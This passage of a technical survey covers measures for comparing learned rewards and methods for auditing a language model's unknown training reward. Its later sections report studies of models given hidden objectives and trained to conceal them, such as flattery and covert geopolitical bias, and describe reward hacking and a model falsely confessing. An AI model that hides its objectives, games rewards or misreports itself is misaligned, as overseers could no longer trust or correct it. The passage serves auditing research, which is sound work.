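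Gleave and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward is at most proportional to the EPIC distance between the two rewards. This holds whatever the environment's transitions are, as long as the sample covers the steps that the two optimal policies take. The bound is loose, however. At $\gamma=0.99$, it multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the reward's typical size. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is uninformative when the distance is above 0.125.

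The distance was more useful in practice than this bound suggests. In one experiment, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards in several ways, measured each reward's distance from the true one on random movements, and trained a new policy on it. They also repeated the training with the wall moved.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | True reward earned | True reward earned, wall moved |
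|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The last row is a reward that the researchers designed to produce a misleading distance. It equals the true reward except near one spot. That spot gives more reward than the goal, but random movements rarely reach it. The measured distance depends heavily on the sample of movements. Adding an expert's movements to the sample raised the distance to 0.40, while using expert movements alone lowered it to almost zero, because experts never go near that spot.

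### Impossible transitions

EPIC combines states at random, so it needs the reward for transitions that can't happen. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid with 100 squares. It has 10,000 pairs of squares, but someone who moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. The data used to learn a reward includes none of the other transitions, so the learned reward's values for them may be arbitrary.

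Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, show how badly this can distort the result. They built a reward that was correct for every possible transition and random for impossible ones. In a simulation with bouncing balls, EPIC gave it a distance of 0.64, close to the value for unrelated rewards, although a policy trained on it performed well. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment instead and gave the same reward a distance of 0.

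DARD also did better than EPIC with learned rewards for a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on a reward learned by regression earned 82, while one trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned only 33. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the better reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.06 for the worse and 0.05 for the better, but few people would have predicted such a large gap between the policies from so small a difference.

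DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same, so it gives up EPIC's main advantage. Wulfe and colleagues also found it sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with very short time steps. DARD has no proven limit on regret, and one of its terms still uses some impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that cycles through three states whatever the actor does. They compare two rewards that are zero for every possible transition and differ only for impossible ones. Every policy earns zero under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

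### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), the family of measures that Skalse and colleagues propose, also averages over the next states that can follow each action. One version picks any fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing at random, and uses its value function to remove potential shaping:

$$\tilde R(x,a)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[R(x,a,x')-V_\pi(x)+\gamma V_\pi(x')\big].$$

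It then scales each adjusted reward to a vector of length 1 and takes half the distance between the two vectors. This value is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. Skalse and Abate place unrelated rewards near 0.5, but half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is 0.71, the same as for EPIC.

An example shows why averaging over next states matters. Suppose an actor chooses between two actions, and either one is followed by sunshine, worth 100, or rain, worth −100, with equal chances. One reward adds 1 for the first action and subtracts 1 for the second, while another does the opposite. The two rewards disagree about every decision, but their correlation is 0.9998 because most of the variation in both comes from the weather. EPIC and DARD therefore both give a distance of 0.01. STARC averages out the weather and gives a distance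 of 1.

The STARC distance between two rewards bounds regret from above and below. When the distance is small, switching to a policy that scores at least as high under one reward can lose only a small share of the other reward's range between its best and worst policies. When the distance is large, at least one such switch loses a large share. Two rewards that are far apart can still have the same best policy, so a reward with a large distance may still be good enough to find the best action.

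In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. The details of the calculation can matter more than the choice of measure. Changing how EPIC rescales rewards and measures distance lowered its correlation to 0.05.

Estimates from samples can be far from the true distance. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues used a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward, which should score 0, scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward scored 1.38, and the reversed reward, which should score 2, scored 1.71. The order is right, but the first estimate is far too high and the last is too low. Noise is the likely cause, since it can make two rewards look less related than they are and so pull both estimates towards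 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Measuring a shaped copy of the known reward as well shows the best score one can expect from such an estimate, which here is 0.90.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC needs a value function, which can take as much computation to estimate as training a policy, the step these measures are meant to avoid. They propose a variant of EPIC with extra averages that make it less sensitive to missing transitions. For a learned reward in a stable environment, STARC is the better choice if there is enough computation to estimate values, and DARD is better otherwise. EPIC is better for rewards that someone wrote as a formula, because these are reliable even for transitions that have never occurred.

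All of these measures need the known reward at many transitions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them mainly for datasets that contain true rewards. If the true reward is hard to measure, one can fit a substitute to a limited sample of it. By the triangle inequality, a learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward.

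### A perfect score with the wrong level

For a single user and a single choice, the three measures all reduce to subtracting the average over the actions and computing the correlation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a similar simplification of EPIC for rewards that depend only on the state reached.

This calculation can give a distance of 0 even when some decoded rewards are wrong. In the five-video example, the rule that rewards an action when $q$ exceeds twice its prior gives average decoded rewards of 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while the true values are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so four of the five are wrong. Subtracting each set's mean leaves 0.72 and four values of −0.18 for the decoded rewards, and 0.64 and four values of −0.16 for the true ones. The two sets are now proportional, so their correlation is exactly 1 and the distance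 is 0.

The error is harmless as long as the app has to show one of these five videos. But suppose the app loses the rights to the first video and may also show nothing, which is worth 0.05 to the user. It should then show one of the other videos, but if it relied on the decoded values it would show nothing. The level also matters when a system compares users, for instance to decide who would benefit from a limited number of recommendations.

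Plotting the decoded values against the true ones can reveal such errors. The line should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, but here the slope is 1.125 and the intercept is −0.11. The read-out formula gives the correct level from the same decoder, so the error comes from the rule that converts probabilities into rewards.

A poor score can be equally misleading. For the user who likes the first two videos 90% and 80% of the time and the others 10%, the ramp gives decoded rewards of about 0.9, 0.11, 0, 0 and 0. The distance from the true values is 0.34, yet the first video is the best action under both rewards.

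### Training a new policy

A more direct test is to train a new policy on the learned reward and measure how much true reward that policy earns. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues did this for three simulated robots. They learned each reward from about 52,000 comparisons, labelled according to the true reward.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
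|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached from the front, so the learned reward rose as the spoon moved towards the back of the patient's head and kept rising after it passed the mouth. The new policy sometimes took the spoon behind the head. The test comparisons could not reveal this because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training data.

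Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Tien and colleagues separate the two causes by using the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and one trained on the true reward. For the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning arm and 3.4 for the arm that usually reached the target, so the reward was at fault. If the successful arm had scored higher, the fault would have been in the training, which failed to find a higher-scoring policy.

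A reward can also fail with one starting policy and succeed with another, and none of the distances above would predict this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studied a case where the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. If the mediocre output was much more common at first, training on the true reward got stuck on it for a long time. Lowering that output's reward to −1 made the reward less accurate but training faster.

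They also trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on comparisons and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and it was negative for some of the language models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also found that some reward models did well on comparisons but much worse when used for training.

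We can set a pass mark on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100%. A learned reward passes if new policies trained on it from scratch, several times and from more than one starting point, reliably reach 95%, or whatever score the application requires. If they fall short, the learned reward fails if it is higher for them than for the policy trained on the true reward. If it is lower for them, the result is inconclusive and the training needs attention first. In the five-video example, random choices earn 0.26 and the best policy earns 0.9, so the pass mark is 0.87.

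Testing a learned reward requires training a new policy on it from scratch. In the maze experiment, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, but new policies trained on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

### Changing the environment

A wrong reward can pass the retraining test because only part of it matters in the original environment. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The system correctly chooses A, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

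The same can happen with an action decoder. For the user who likes the first video 90% of the time and the second 80%, a slight error in $q$ can lower the second video's decoded reward to 0. A policy trained on the decoded rewards still shows the first video and passes. Without the first video, it chooses at random and earns 0.275 on average, instead of the 0.8 it could have earned.

The transfer test keeps the learned reward fixed, changes which actions are available or where they lead, and trains new policies on the learned reward and on the true one. The changes should be able to expose a mistake in the learned reward. In a small grid that Gleave and colleagues designed, two rewards had the same best route as long as every move succeeded. Once the actor could slip, the best policy for one reward incurred a small penalty to stay away from a cliff, while the best policy for the other did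 not. Moving the starting point along the shared route would not have revealed this difference.

A reward passes if it reaches the 95% mark in every changed environment. An average could hide a complete failure in one environment behind good results in nine harmless variations. The analyst should choose the changes before seeing any results. In the maze with the moved wall, the rewards from regression and comparisons pass, and both AIRL rewards fail.

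### Altering one feature at a time

In the last test, the analyst looks for the cause of an error by changing one feature of the feedback and keeping everything else the same. For example, the analyst can add tears to a recorded reaction from the user who cries at one sad video whether or not she likes it. If this raises the decoded reward for that video from 0 to 1, the decoder is using tears to recognise the video. The result is easy to judge when the reward is known, because we know which features should matter.

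For written feedback, comparing the average decoded reward of polite and rude replies would not isolate the effect of politeness, since polite replies may also follow better answers. One could ask a language model to rewrite each reply with only the politeness changed, but it might correct spelling or shorten sentences along the way. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve a similar problem for reward models by rewriting twice. If $y^-$ is a reply without the feature and $y^{-+}$ is that version rewritten to put the feature back, the effect is the average of

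$$\hat r(y^{-+})-\hat r(y^-).$$

Both versions have now been through the language model, so its incidental corrections tend to cancel.

The researchers tested this with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6, and a rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But the language model had also corrected the spelling. When it rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. As the researchers added more mistakes, the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero, while the other two methods became increasingly wrong. For several leading reward models, the double rewrite also gave much smaller estimates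 of the effect of length than plain averages did.

The method assumes that the incidental changes are the same in both directions and don't alter the feature's effect. Some edits also produce feedback that cannot occur, such as a full replay with no viewing time. The decoder has no training data for such cases, so its response to them means little, much like a learned reward's value for an impossible transition.

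Even a perfect edit needs a baseline, because rewording alone often changes a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends measuring how much the output changes after edits that should make no difference. If harmless rephrasing changes the decoded reward by 0.05 on average and removing politeness changes it by 0.06, there is little reason to attribute the change to politeness. A change of 0.3 would be a problem, because it would suggest that politeness itself affects the decoded reward.

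A decoder passes if features that don't affect the true reward change the decoder's reward no more than harmless edits do, and features that do affect the true reward change it clearly more, and in the right direction. It fails if it clearly violates either condition. Kongsilp's early judge, which misread polite messages from users who had given up, would fail on politeness. Reber and colleagues caution that a reward model's sensitivity to a feature doesn't show how a policy trained on it will behave, so a failure is a reason to retrain a policy and check whether it exploits that feature.

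## Auditing a trained model whose reward is unknown

An outside auditor can collect a language model's answers but usually can't see the reward its developers used in training. The auditor has to state what the model appears to optimise and how strong the evidence is. Reward distances and retraining tests can't be used directly for this, because both compare an inferred reward with a known one.

Asking the model about its objectives is unreliable. In a test described in *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to an ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It falsely confessed four times, including once to having a hidden objective.

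Most audits compare the trained model's behaviour with that of a baseline, usually the same model before it was trained on the reward. The auditor gives both models the same prompts and assumes that the trained model's answers score higher under the unknown reward. Without a baseline, the auditor couldn't separate the effects of the reward from habits the model had already learned from ordinary text.

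### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal representation of a text. The method looks for weights that score non-toxic texts as far above toxic ones as possible, with a heavier penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

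The paper's abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but its detailed results are 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The "preferences" are toxicity labels on 500 test sentences, half of them toxic. The accuracy therefore shows that the inferred reward classifies toxicity fairly well, but not that it is the reward used in training.

An appendix compares the two rewards. For the larger model, they agreed on 72% of the test sentences. The appendix's figures imply that the training reward matched the labels about 83% of the time and the inferred reward about 85%. Two classifiers with these error rates would agree on roughly 70% of sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated. So the method found what toxic sentences have in common, but there is little sign that it found the training reward's quirks, which an auditor would most want to know about.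 The smaller model's inferred reward correctly classified 99% of the harmless sentences but only half of the toxic ones.

The successful runs also had unusually clean evidence. Each training step drew 50 toxic and 50 harmless sentences from a pool of 1,500 labelled ones, which the researchers treat as perfect demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a small model whose toxicity training had hardly worked, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. This is expected, because outputs that training barely changed contain little evidence about the reward.

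The results were also ambiguous. Sixty passes through the training procedure gave 60 different rewards, and Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some gave toxic text a large penalty, while others gave harmless text a large bonus. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the reward that suits the task. The variety is less useful to an auditor, who has to report on the model as it is.

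The larger model's inferred reward separated toxic from harmless text more clearly, with average scores 2.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.9 for the smaller model. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Retraining on the inferred reward was a better test for the smaller model, whose chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, the original training had lowered this chance only from 23.7% to 22.2%, which left almost no effect to reproduce.

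### Prompts that separate two rewards

An auditor can deal with ambiguity by assigning a probability to each candidate reward and looking for prompts on which the candidates disagree. Suppose a developer has penalised either swear words or insults, and the auditor considers these equally likely. In 1,000 ordinary conversations, every insult contains a swear word and every swear word is part of an insult. The two rewards predict the same answers with the same probabilities, so the auditor still gives each a 50% probability, and would do so after any number of similar conversations.

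The auditor then writes ten prompts that ask for a warm message between friends who swear a lot. If the developer penalised only insults, each answer should contain a swear word with probability 0.8. If the developer penalised swear words, the probability is 0.4. Eight of the ten answers contain one. Each of these doubles the odds in favour of the insult reward, and each of the other two divides them by 3:

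$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.6}\right)^{2}=\frac{256}{9}=28.4.$$

Odds of 28.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 97%. If the auditor had initially given the insult reward a 10% probability, the same answers would have raised it to 76%.

The calculation compares only the rewards on the auditor's list. If the list had included a third candidate, a penalty for a hostile tone, that was equally likely at the start and made the same predictions as the insult reward, those two would have ended at 49% each. The calculation also assumes the ten answers are independent. If the prompts are so similar that the model is in effect repeating one decision, the evidence is closer to that of a single answer, and a single answer would raise the belief only to 67%.

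Choosing prompts for which the candidates' predictions differ widely matters far more than using many prompts. On average, a prompt for which the candidates predict 0.8 and 0.4 provides about 400 times as much evidence as one for which they predict 0.52 and 0.50, if the first candidate is right.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, later presented at ICLR 2026, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian inference to a continuous range of rewards. Their models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For the main experiments, they trained models against a toxicity classifier and collected continuations of about 20 tokens before and after training. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,000 text openings.

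The first stage produces a distribution over rewards, each of which is again a weighted sum of internal features, $R_\theta(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a)$. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centered at zero. The researchers update these distributions with the Bradley-Terry model, counting the trained model's continuation as the winner of each pair and the baseline's as the loser. Computing the updated distribution exactly is impractical, so they approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

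The second stage measures the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant and tries to reduce it. The log-determinant here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower number means a narrower range of rewards. The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and use the result of each round as the starting point for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, a single round gave a log-determinant of −196 and five rounds gave −897, while accuracy on pairs was about the same, at 76% and 75%.

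The model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so this drop of 701 means that the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%. Splitting the data into rounds can't reduce ambiguity by itself, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in batches. The reduction must come from additional data or from the approximation.

The approximation can hide the most important kind of ambiguity. If swear words and insults always occur together, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. A method that gives each weight a separate distribution will make both weights look nearly certain. The log-determinant can therefore fall sharply even though the auditor still can't tell which of the two the developer penalised.

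The second stage also flags inputs for which the inferred reward is unreliable. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and checked whether the inferred reward had higher variance for the resulting outputs. They report the AUC, the chance that a random output from an altered prompt gets a higher score than a random output from an unaltered one; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.88 for the variance, about 0.63 to 0.70 for the average inferred reward and about 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier.

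The variance was also closely correlated (0.989) with how far an output was from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula for the variance of a weighted sum, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\phi_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$. The variance grows as the features move away from their average values, so it detects unusual inputs. An auditor should distrust the inferred reward for a flagged input, but the flag doesn't show that the model exploits the keyword.

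In the third stage, the researchers train the baseline again, using the average inferred reward. The model trained on the reward from the first round of inference avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became less toxic about as quickly as a model trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards are safe to train on for this task, but weaker evidence about which reward the developer used, since many different penalties on hostile language would lower toxicity.

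The researchers also tested the method on helpfulness, using a separate reward model as the known answer. The AUC here is the probability that a good text scores higher than a bad one.

| Task | Model | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC for single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
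| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

A larger model helped with toxicity but hardly at all with helpfulness, which is harder to express as a weighted sum of fixed features. *Learning from Failures* (2025) proposes giving more weight to pairs on which the inferred reward is wrong or uncertain, since only these can rule out candidate rewards. One version identifies mistakes by comparing the inferred reward with true labels, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

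### Rewards that people can read

Thousands of weights on a network's internal features tell most readers very little. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, search for a reward in the form of a short Python program. The search has four steps:

1. A language model looks at records of expert behaviour and random behaviour, and writes several programs that should score the expert's states higher.
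2. The classifier from AIRL measures how well each program tells the two kinds of record apart.
3. The language model receives one of the better programs along with examples that it scores badly, and writes a new version. The search keeps the best programs and repeats this step.
4. A new policy trains on the best program. Its behaviour joins the non-expert records, and the search starts again.

The tests covered mazes, phone apps and four simulated robots. On the robot tasks, with GPT-4o writing the programs, policies trained on the inferred reward earned 77% to 97% as much as policies trained on the true reward. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

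An auditor could search such a program for a suspicious line, such as one that adds points for longer answers. But Sapora and colleagues didn't try to audit language models, and qualities like tact are hard to write as code. A readable reward can also be wrong. When training on a program goes badly, the method has the language model rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's path. Lines added for this purpose make learning easier, but they aren't evidence of what the expert wanted.

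Another way to get a readable answer is to choose a few meaningful quantities in advance and infer only their weights. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model that psychologists developed for polite speech. In a typical test, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the prompt gives the speaker's real opinion on a scale of one to five stars. The language model picks one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The softmax rule is applied to

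$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first term rewards a reply that lets the listener infer the true rating. The second rewards a reply that suggests a high rating, and the third rewards one that makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness.

Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" assigns probability 0.9 to one star and expects 1.1 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" assigns probability 0.3 to one star and expects 2.5 on average. Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability, so "terrible" scores −0.1 and "not amazing" scores −1.2. Their kindness scores are the expected stars, 1.1 and 2.5. Leaving out the third term, "terrible" scores 0.6 higher overall with weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness. With weights of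 0.4 and 0.6, "not amazing" scores 0.4 higher. The analyst uses the same model to infer the weights from the replies.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and by more than it does in people. The researchers also followed eight training runs of open models. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm. An auditor who sees only the final model could therefore mistake a tendency of the starting model for an effect of the reward.

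On held-out replies, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This shows the fitted weights carry information, but random weights are a weak baseline. Comparing the full model with one that has only one of the three terms would better test whether there is a trade-off.

### Probes of internal activations

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the network's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used probes to look for traces of the training feedback. In one experiment, they rewarded three small models for using positive words, taking each word's score from a published list. They then tried to predict these scores from activations in the five layers that had changed most during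 training.

The probes usually predicted the sign of a word's score correctly, for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but they estimated the size of the score poorly. The Kendall rank correlation between predicted and true scores was only 0.02 to 0.09, so a probe would put two randomly chosen words in the right order 51% to 55% of the time. For one model, the probe scored "precious" at −0.81 when the true score was 2.7.

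For models trained to be helpful and harmless, or trained to be toxic, probes distinguished positively rated text from negatively rated text with at least 99.8% accuracy. This amounts to distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, which may be possible from a language model's activations before any feedback training. Running the same probe on the baseline model would show how much of the accuracy comes from the reward.

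*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) found that a small set of neurons holds much of the information about expected success. The activity of some neurons predicts how well the current answer will turn out, and the activity of others tracks how this prediction changes from step to step. The paper uses these neurons to estimate a model's confidence and guide its search for answers. A prediction of success is closer to the value function than to the reward, so an auditor who finds such neurons still has to work out what counts as success.

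*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the property. Changing the activations is a better test. When Marks and colleagues switched off features that GPT-4 had identified as related to the training task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 for another, but did not fall for the third.

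### Trials with planted rewards

Nobody can check the result of an audit if the model's true reward is unknown. Researchers therefore test an auditing method by training a model on a reward they choose, hiding that reward from the method and comparing it with the method's answer. The toxicity experiments above are simple trials of this kind. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader trial with five reward models, which covered qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

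The method gives a network five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the baseline, and trains it to pick out the trained model's answer. The network scores each answer, and a softmax over the five scores gives the probability of picking each one. If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the others score 0, the network picks it with probability $e^2/(e^2+4)=0.65$. With enough data, the score approaches the implicit reward, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. The method needs only the answers, whereas the implicit reward formula also needs their probabilities.

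The rank correlation between the inferred and planted rewards was 0.81 to 0.89 for models trained from Llama-2-7B, and the two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The amount of data mattered, as the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000. The researchers also tried to recreate the trained model from the baseline in several ways:

| Policy | Average planted reward | Divergence from the trained model |
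|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 0.046 |
| Imitation of the trained model's answers | 3.78 | 0.044 |
| Training on the inferred reward | 4.41 | 0.024 |
| DPO, with the trained model's answers as winners | 4.52 | 0.018 |
| Trained model | 4.55 | 0 |

Training on the inferred reward recovered 94% of the improvement in the planted reward, just below the 95% pass mark suggested earlier. It closed only about half of the divergence, so the new model earned a similar reward while still writing somewhat differently. DPO made a better copy without producing a separate reward to inspect, so a good copy alone doesn't show that anyone has understood the reward.

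Beigi and colleagues then split the inferred reward into contributions from many features, to find those responsible for reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without giving better answers. In a model that had learned to write at length, they found features for repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. A score built from such features detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. But finding the features requires roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, so the method is best at measuring a problem the auditor already suspects.

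A hidden tendency is harder to find when nobody suspects it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted the behaviours with example conversations or fictional documents instead of a reward, and trained the models not to admit to them. The trials therefore test whether an auditor can find a hidden tendency, which is only part of recovering a reward.

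The auditor was an AI agent that could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read internal activations helped with some of the easier models but did worse than the best prompting tools. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%.

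Audit results can look much better when researchers already know which prompts trigger the hidden objective. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. They compared internal features on prompts that triggered the objective and on control prompts, and found features that identified it. Suppressing these features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. This is strong evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, but a real auditor wouldn't start with prompts that trigger the hidden objective.

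Models with planted behaviours also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right.

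Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 small models that other researchers had given a hidden decision rule. The originals had lost some of their general conversational ability, and DPO restored much of it. In a second collection of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words recovered the planted behaviour better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Testing a useful tool on damaged models could therefore make it look worthless. Auditors should test tools on models that still behave normally apart from the planted reward.

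### Models without a single reward

Most of these methods infer a single reward, but a model may pursue different rewards in different contexts. In Murthy and colleagues' study, the balance between honesty and kindness changed with the instructions. An auditor who ignores the instructions can mistake two strong but opposite preferences for indifference. A Bayesian audit would assign more probability to this wrong answer as the data grew, because it assumes that one reward explains all the behavior and can't describe a model that switches between several.

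Beigi and colleagues reply that an audit needs only a reward that explains how training changed the model's behaviour and helps developers correct problems, even if it isn't the exact training reward. This standard is reasonable for comparing two versions of a model on familiar prompts, but a reward that meets it is weaker evidence of what the model will do on unfamiliar ones.

Another response to the objection is to treat the instructions as part of the context, so that one function $R(x,a)$ covers both preferences. But any behaviour can be fitted by some reward of this kind, so a good fit alone doesn't answer the objection. The auditor has to test whether the reward predicts answers to new kinds of prompt. If weights fitted to replies about cakes and poems also predict replies about presentations, one reward is a useful description of how the model gives feedback. If every topic or instruction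 needs its own weights, the auditor should report them separately rather than claim to have found the model's overall reward.
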